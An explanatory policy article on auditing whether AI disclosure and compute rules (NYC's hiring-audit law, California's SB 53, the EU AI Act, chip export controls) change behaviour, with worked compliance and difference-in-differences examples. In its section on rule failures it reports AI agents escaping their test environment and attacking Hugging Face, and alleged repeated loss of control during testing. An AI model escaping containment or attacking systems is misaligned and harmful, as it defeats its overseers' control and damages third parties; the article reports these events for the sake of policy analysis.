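# Whether AI disclosure and compute rules reach their intended targets, and how to audit it

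## AI disclosure and compute rules, and what it means to reach a target

AI disclosure rules require companies to publish or report information about their AI systems, or to label AI use and AI-made content. Compute rules either impose duties on any developer that trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or limit who may obtain the advanced chips that perform those operations. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, New York City has enforced a disclosure rule for hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union and California have phased in rules for AI developers since August 2025.

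The target of an AI disclosure or compute rule is the parties or activity that lawmakers set out to change. A law can be in force, and companies can file paperwork under it, without the target changing much. To find out whether it has changed, researchers need data from after the rule took effect and some estimate of what would have happened without it. They also need the details of the law, which determine who must do what, from what date, and how much of it outsiders can see.

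### Disclosure and training-compute rules

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide to the law, it applies to employers and employment agencies that use such a tool "in the city", which usually means for a job tied to a New York office. The tool must rely on machine learning or a similar technique and substantially assist or replace human discretion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and compares each group's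 rate with the most favoured group's. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people who have not applied, and the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for the audit.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (FLOPs), including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

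Under California's SB 53, all frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes, and the state attorney general enforces them. By 1 January 2027 and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify which developers the definitions cover.

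*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), lists New York and Illinois among the places with frameworks modelled on California's SB 53. According to Cooley (2026), New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for incident reports (72 hours) and higher fines. By October 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more California bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

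Two more California laws cover training data and AI-made media. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. It has no compute or revenue threshold and has been in force since 1 January 2026. As of April 2026, the law firm Cooley knew of no enforcement, no guidance from the attorney general and no settled format for the summaries.

The AI Transparency Act (SB 942, as amended by AB 853) covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Since 2 August 2026, these companies must embed a hidden label in every image, video or audio clip their systems make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that detects their own systems' output (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). AI-written text is exempt.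 Duties begin on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and on 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. In August 2026 the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove the million-user threshold.

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. Unlike in California, training a general-purpose model above the threshold creates a presumption that it carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model does not belong in the category. If the classification stands, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to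 fine developers a year later.

Article 50 of the same Act is a pure disclosure rule. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, and to notify anyone exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that EU negotiators delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but kept the August 2026 date for Article 50. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark those systems' output.

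The American state laws have survived a year of federal pressure. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, but no federal statute overrides them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. Its original text would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors outlined a revision on 19 November 2026 that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

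### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and added a test based on processing power per unit of chip area.

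The 2023 rule also restricted shipments to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how AI chip imports into Southeast Asia climbed as that business grew. In 2025 BIS also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, before it had a replacement ready.

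BIS then loosened its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for China case by case for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's leading products. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, explains the two main conditions. Exports may not exceed half the volume of the same chip shipped to US customers, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not reduce supply for American buyers. IFP estimated that the cap could permit up to a million chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 by 11 May but none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

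The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give Chinese customers remote access to a "significant volume" of computing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters,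 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From target to outcome

A rule's effect can be traced through five stages: its target, its legal scope, compliance, changed behaviour, and a changed outcome. Local Law 144 shows how a rule can succeed or fail at each stage separately. Its target is employers whose software may screen people out unfairly, but its legal scope is narrower because of how it defines a tool. Employers comply by commissioning an audit and posting it. Changed behaviour would be an employer fixing or dropping a biased tool, and the outcome would be fairer hiring. According to the city's guide, the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result, though other laws against discrimination may push the employer to act.

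Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose lawmakers want to influence 100 companies, and their definition takes in 60 of them. Coverage, the share of the target within the law's scope, is 60%. Of those 60 companies, 30 do what the rule requires, which is a compliance rate of 50%. The rule has then reached

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30,

or 30% of its target. A press release could truthfully report that half of all covered companies comply, while 70 of the 100 companies that worried lawmakers have disclosed nothing.

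Even the 30% compliance rate doesn't measure whether anyone changed their behaviour. If 24 of the 30 companies had been publishing the same information for years, the rule changed the disclosures of only six, and perhaps two of those then changed how they use their software. The rate can also understate the rule's effect. A company that abandons a dubious tool to avoid auditing it posts no audit, so a compliance count would miss it, even though the rule changed its conduct more than any other company's. The rule's reach also depends on what is counted. If the 30 compliant companies handle 80% of all job applications, the rule reaches 30% of employers but 80% of applications, and lawmakers may care more about the second figure.

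For some rules, information is part of the outcome. Ziosi describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, the law could partly succeed even if it made no model safer in its first year, as long as the state learned something it would not otherwise have known.

### How rules fail

A rule misses its target when the behaviour that concerned lawmakers lies outside its legal scope. Among the chip controls, rented computing is the clearest case, because a Chinese developer could train on restricted chips while everyone involved followed the rule as they understood it. A similar gap appeared in SB 53 within seven months of it taking effect. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California's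 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That view fits the statute's wording. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

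California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the official list of critical safety incidents could be short even when developers often lose control of their agents. Closing such a gap would require changing the definition of a critical safety incident, since stricter enforcement would not help.

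A target ignores a rule when the rule covers it and it does not comply. Few New York employers have posted the audits that Local Law 144 calls for, though it is hard to establish how many of them must post one. Smugglers have carried restricted chips into China. Enforcement matters here, but fines have been rare under the EU's data protection law. PPC Land reports that 1.3% of cases under that law ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, and 0.03% in the Netherlands. These figures are weak evidence about how many companies will comply with Article 50, because they concern another law and a regulator can correct a company without fining it. They do suggest that a company tempted to ignore Article 50 would have little reason to fear a fine soon.

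The third kind of failure is a reversed effect, in which the target's response works against the rule's aim. SB 53 creates incentives for this. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Its next framework might satisfy every item in the statute but give the public less information than the voluntary document it replaced. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents runs from discovery, which gives developers a slight reason not to look for them. The existence of these incentives doesn't prove that any developer has acted on them. But an auditor who records only whether a framework exists would count a less informative one as a success.

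IFP's work on the H200 suggests how chip supply could cause a reversal. Assuming a fixed supply of high-speed memory, IFP calculates that producing 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which use the same memory. American customers would then lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as the exported chips provide. The rule's certification requirement is meant to prevent this, but BIS supplied no method for checking the certificates. IFP found only weak evidence that selling chips from existing stock would have the same effect, so the danger comes from new production.

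### Whether the rule made the difference

A rule is binding on a company if it makes the company act differently than it otherwise would have. Much regulation is not binding in this sense, at least at first, because lawmakers often write down what the better companies already do. For example, in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature states that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published risk frameworks, and that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. An auditor who measured the law's effect by counting published frameworks in 2026 would therefore credit it with documents that predate it. It would be better to examine the late adopters, the content of the frameworks, and the duties that companies had not already taken on voluntarily.

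A requirement to continue publishing can still have value. A company under commercial pressure might have stopped publishing in 2027, and a law that prevents this is binding from the moment the company would have stopped. This effect is invisible in the data, which show only that the company published in both 2026 and 2027.

What would have happened without the rule is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, since the same company cannot both live under a law and not live under it in the same year, so researchers have to estimate it from something else. The most common method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a group that the rule affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparable group that the rule does not affect:

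effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

Suppose researchers score developers on a checklist of 100 disclosures, one year before a law and one year after. The scores are averages and are again invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Exempt developers | 30 | 42 | +12 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the law's effect at 20 − 12 = 8 points. It assumes that without the law, covered developers would have improved by the same 12 points as exempt developers, rising from 40 to 52 instead of 60. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 20 points because it includes those 12 points. Comparing the two groups only after the law would give 18 because it includes the ten-point lead covered developers already had.

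This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. If covered developers would have gained 15 of their 20 points anyway, perhaps because large customers had begun to demand documentation, the law's true effect is 5 points. If they would have gained 25 points without the law, it reduced their gain by 5. Researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together in the years before the law. A good match makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because no one can observe what would have happened without the law after it took effect.

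The method is harder to apply to AI rules for three reasons. First, very few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, so one company can change the result. If six developers are covered and one raises its score by 48 points, the group's average rises by eight, which is the whole effect in the example. Second, exempt companies may copy the covered ones. If five of the exempt group's 12 points came from imitation, the law's effect on covered developers was 13 points, not the eight the formula gives. Third, the "before" period must end before companies start responding to the law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, and a developer that rewrote its framework that November was probably already responding to it.

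For chips, even the date the prohibition began is disputed. National Law Review reports that BIS maintains its 2023 rule always prohibited renting restricted chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Many of the companies concerned, however, seem to have believed the practice was lawful until November 2026. A study of behaviour should probably use the later date, since a company can hardly respond to a prohibition it does not know about.

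Overlapping laws make a clean comparison group even harder to find. California's AI Transparency Act and Article 50 of the EU AI Act both began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Californian law exempts text, but Article 50 covers both text and images, so AI-written text is not a clean comparison group for AI-made images. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December to mark their output, so for four months the Californian duty applied to them but the European marking duty did not. Even in those months, a company preparing for December may have started labelling early and everywhere. Images are also easier to mark than text, so labelling of the two would probably have followed different trends even without the European law.

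## Counting compliance from what companies make public

When a rule requires companies to publish something, outsiders can check whether they have done it. Researchers list the companies the rule covers, search each one's public pages for the required item, save what they find and test whether it meets the rule's requirements. The share that pass is the compliance rate. The companies don't have to cooperate, and another team can repeat the check a year later.

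Finding a disclosure is good evidence of compliance, but failing to find one proves a violation only if the rule covers the company, the rule requires it to publish the disclosure somewhere the researchers looked, and the deadline has passed. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, outsiders seldom know whether the law covers a given employer.

### Local Law 144 and null compliance

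For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched for the audits and notices the law requires between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and the employers from an earlier pilot search, and removed companies based far from New York. They then randomly sampled 391 of the remaining 511 employers.

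After an hour of training, a class of 155 Cornell students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The students recorded anything that could plausibly qualify, and the researchers then removed the mistakes. Only 31% of the documents that students recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports. Employers' websites also carried privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which were easy to confuse with them. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers to ask whether the team had missed anything, and found two more audits through the replies.

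| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The notice count is the less reliable figure, because employers may send the notice to applicants by mail or email, and the students did not apply for any jobs.

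Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether that 95% of employers broke the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software is in scope. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each. Applicants cannot see these weights, and a company can change them to avoid an audit.

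Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for cases where outsiders can't count missing paperwork as a violation because they can't tell which employers are in scope. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, which is in fact either complying or not.

They give seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The employer may use no such software, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, since the trade was new at the time. It may have paid for an audit and chosen not to post it, or posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them. It may also notify applicants privately. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but a student searching online can't tell them apart.

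They also look the same to a job applicant, who can't tell from a missing audit whether there is anything to complain about. This matters because the city relies on complaints to enforce the law. A state audit later examined how well that works.

Of the 26 employers that answered the Consumer Reports emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits. To comply with the law, the remaining employer had chosen not to use automated hiring tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. A count of posted audits would not show that change.

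### What the count can establish

Even without knowing how many employers use covered software, one can work out what each possible answer would imply:

compliance rate = audits found ÷ (employers searched × share using covered tools).

| Share of the 391 using covered tools | Employers in scope | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |
| 50% | about 196 | about 9% |
| 10% | about 39 | about 46% |
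| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

The 18 audits are therefore consistent with any level of compliance among covered employers, from almost none to full. Neither extreme is likely, but the search alone can't rule either out. Only information about which employers use the software can narrow the range.

The employers' replies offer a little of that information. If the law applied to 3 in 26 employers across the whole sample, as it did among those who replied, about 45 would be in scope and compliance would be around 40%. That estimate is probably too high, because the employers who replied were a small, self-selected group, and outsiders can't check their statements that the law didn't apply to them.

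The number of audits found is also uncertain. If the students missed a quarter of the audits employers had posted, the true total would be 24, and the estimate of 9% would rise to 12%. Other errors would make the estimate too high. The sample included employers from the pilot search, which had already found 14 employer audits, so it probably contained more publishers than a random draw of New York employers would. At least one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. If it was right, it should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

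The law applies to jobs tied to New York, so the 267 employers with openings there make a better denominator than all 391. These employers had posted 14 audits, which gives a compliance rate of 5% if all 267 used covered tools and 52% if a tenth did, a range about as wide as before.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) tried to collect every audit they could find instead of sampling employers. Their team of six, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours on the search. They checked careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. Finding one audit on an auditor's website often led them to several more.

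By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. Some of the organisations were software vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything.

Employers and auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the team began making permanent copies. They had to drop one report that vanished before they had saved it properly. A researcher who starts looking two years after a law takes effect may find only the latest version of each document and be unable to tell what changed.

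The collection also offers a limited check on compliance with the law's annual audit requirement. Of 25 reports from 2023, 13 (52%) were followed by a 2024 report. Null compliance is less of a problem here, because an employer that posted an audit in 2023 had more or less accepted that the law applied to it. But 52% is still an imperfect measure of compliance, because vendors had no duty to renew, employers that had dropped their tools needed no new audit, and some second audits may not yet have been due when the search ended.

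Readers can learn much less from the audits about whether a particular employer hires fairly. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. One auditor used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. For tools that produce scores, auditors must calculate how often each group scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, and groups that score above the median at equal rates may not reach the top 10% at equal rates.

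Missing information about applicants is an even larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the required calculations leave those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If *a* members of a group applied and *s* of them advanced, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, then the group's true selection rate lies between

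*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and none advanced, and the higher one that they all did.

Suppose 100 women applied and 45 advanced, while half of the men advanced. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the most successful group, or 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Now suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and their impact ratio falls to 0.6. If all 50 were women who advanced, the women's rate rises to about 63%, which is about 1.27 times the men's rate.

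With these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. That is a worst case, since the applicants of unknown background are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the team assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even then, a published ratio of, say, 0.85 doesn't prove that a tool passes.

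### Selective publication

The 0.8 level is known as the four-fifths rule. It is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require any tool to meet it, but almost all the tools in the first count appeared to. Wright and colleagues found 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those 13 reports were below 0.8.

Hiring software in New York may really be that even-handed, or employers with poor results may be keeping them private. Posting a poor result gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who might sue, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Lawyers may well advise that breaking the local law is safer. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 with good results post them, and only two of the other 50 do, the public sees 42 audits, and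 about 95% of them show a ratio of at least 0.8.

There is some direct evidence that this happens. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer removed its report before the student searches began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked.

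In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits. This is a share of audits, whereas the earlier 2.3% is a share of ratios, so the two figures may be consistent. Wright's 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had the same independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough reconciliation, because real ratios aren't independent and the two collections differ in date and make-up.

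Many organisations did publish unflattering numbers, so selective publication can't be total, but it could still be substantial. The published audits alone can't show how substantial, because nobody knows how many audits companies have kept private or what those contain. The auditors' accounts are better evidence, though they come from a few people describing clients they did not name.

### Testing whether a required tool works

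California's AI Transparency Act was easier to check from outside, at least at first. Anyone can see whether a company runs a public image generator and offers the required detection tool, and estimates from web-traffic firms indicate whether the generator had more than a million monthly users, the law's original threshold.

In August 2026, when the duty to offer a detector began, the news outlet Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a test of 13 companies that passed the million-user threshold on such estimates. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, image generators such as Midjourney, the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno, and TikTok. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS then ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every image made by its own AI.

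Six of the 13 companies (46%) had a detector, but only one company's detector had a perfect record on its own images. Counting only whether a detector existed would have missed most of the problem. The other five detectors did not necessarily all fail on images, since two of the 13 companies make audio.

The missing detectors are stronger evidence about California's law than about Europe's. Only the 82 companies that had signed the relevant part of the EU's code of practice had agreed to build one, and the EU's grace period for existing systems had months left. A count of dedicated detectors could also understate how many companies offer some form of detection, because a company can build detection into a general product. According to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, people can check for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, through the Gemini chatbot, the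 Chrome browser and Google Search.

EBU Spotlight notes that SynthID can work less well on heavily compressed or heavily edited content, and images that circulate online have often been both compressed and edited. A thorough test of a detector would use original files, compressed and cropped copies of them, and genuine photographs. The photographs are needed because a detector that answered "AI-made" every time would recognise 100% of its company's images. Even a detector that recognises all of 40 test images could still miss up to about 7% of images in general use, at the usual 95% confidence level.

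Anyone who repeats the August test will be measuring compliance with a different law. Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the million-user threshold and replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", which a company may obtain from a third party. A company with no detector in August could now comply by offering a third party's tool, so an improvement since then might reflect an easier requirement. The compliance rate is also harder to calculate, because the law now covers many more companies and no traffic ranking will list all of them.

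Indicator has also tested the labels that social media platforms attach to AI-made posts. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best at 55%. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress, while Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

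In a second audit, in 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Both audits came before California's law took effect, and its duties for large platforms don't begin until 1 January 2027, so the audits provide a baseline rather than a measure of legal compliance. Most platforms were already improving, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the law's effect.

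### When a public register supplies the list

Data brokers are companies that buy and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California's Delete Act of 2023 requires them to join a public register and to post the number of privacy requests they receive from consumers. It isn't an AI law, although brokers must now also disclose whether they have sold data to generative AI developers. Researchers counting compliance with the act can start with an official list of companies that have declared themselves covered.

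Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, read the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025, and again at least 45 days after the reporting deadline of 1 July. Brokers had to report five kinds of request, such as requests to delete data and requests not to sell it. After the deadline, 9.2% of brokers (about 48) met all the reporting requirements, and 45% reported nothing. The researchers could call the brokers that reported nothing "plainly in violation", whereas Wright and colleagues could not say this of New York employers that published nothing.

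More brokers reported each kind of request after the deadline than before it. This suggests the deadline had some effect, though the study had no comparison group and brokers had known about the requirement for years. Brokers risked little by ignoring the requirement, because the law sets no fine for failing to post the figures, although California can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register.

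The compliance rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. Under the strict measure, a broker fails if it omits any one item, and only 9% passed. But 53% reported deletion requests, and 36% reported requests to limit the use of sensitive data. All these figures are correct, and an evaluator should publish them together. They cover only the reporting duty, so the title of Stanford University's summary, *Study finds only 9% of data brokers follow California’s privacy law* (2026), goes too far. The law contains many other duties, and on one of them, the researchers found that 57% of brokers gave consumers a way to exercise all their privacy rights.

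A register has gaps too, because it lists only the brokers that chose to sign up, and the worst offenders may not have. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* compared state registers in April 2025 and found 291 companies that had registered elsewhere but not in California. Some may have had no duty to register there, for example because they sold only Texans' data.

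Those 291 companies allow the same bounds calculation as in New York. If all of them belonged on California's register and none posted its figures, full compliance would fall from 48 of 522 (9.2%) to 48 of 813 (5.9%). The true range may be narrower, because California's register gained nearly 100 brokers after April and some of the 291 may be among them. Brokers that registered in no state could lower the rate further. A range of roughly 6% to 9% is still far more informative than New York's 5% to 100%.

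A register also does not guarantee that the disclosures are accurate. When a broker left a figure blank on its registration form, California's privacy agency recorded it as zero, so researchers could not tell whether the broker had received no requests or had declined to answer. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the 2026 register with the figures brokers had posted for the same year. Only 27 of the 457 brokers they could match had identical numbers in both places.

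Researchers can also test whether brokers do what they advertise. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a team at the University of California, Irvine asked 543 registered brokers what data they held on the researchers, and 40% never replied. Like the detector tests, these requests identify companies that have the required page on their websites but don't deliver what it offers.

### Missing evidence in incident reports

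In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to judge compliance from public accounts of AI failures. They took 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. They used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that a company had met its duties under the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary American risk framework. They concluded that 77.1% of the incidents were non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

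That figure does not measure violations of Article 72. Monitoring takes place inside a company, and a journalist writing about a faulty system may not know about it or have any reason to mention it. For the GDPR, Mumtaz and colleagues classified 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having "insufficient evidence", because public reports rarely reveal whether a company has carried out internal data-protection checks. Such reports rarely reveal monitoring either, so if the study had used that label for Article 72 too, it would probably have applied to most of the 77.1%.

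The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so no incident from 2020 to 2023 can have violated it. Most later incidents happened before the Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems took effect. The American framework is voluntary, so nobody can violate it in a legal sense.

Mumtaz and colleagues also rated 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, so part of the gap follows from the definition. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't correct for this circularity. The internal group also contained only 24 incidents, and the database probably leaves out many problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

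The keyword counts are better read as a measure of what the public learns when an AI system fails. Reports on only 9.4% of the incidents contained evidence of continuous monitoring. A rise in that share once the European duties apply would be weak evidence that companies are monitoring more, or at least talking about it more.

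## Tracking AI developers' disclosures before and after a law

To measure the effect of California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, researchers need to compare what the same developers disclosed before and after each law, and work out what else changed at the same time. Counting documents would reveal little, because the leading AI developers published safety policies and model documentation before any law required them to.

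### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known record of this kind covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build products such as chatbots. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. About a third of the indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, a third cover the model itself, and a third cover its distribution and use. Two more editions have followed.

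| Edition | Developers | Source of information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, researchers' searches for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between the first two editions, before the EU or California had any disclosure duties in force for these developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers scored only what was already public, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the index, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If a disclosure law had taken effect between the two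 editions, all 21 points would have looked like its effect in a before-and-after comparison.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in any clear way, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. The mix of companies also changed, and xAI, a newcomer, scored only 14. Half as many companies sent in reports as the year before, and companies that engage with the researchers tend to score better. In 2025, companies that replied to their draft scores gained nearly ten points on average.

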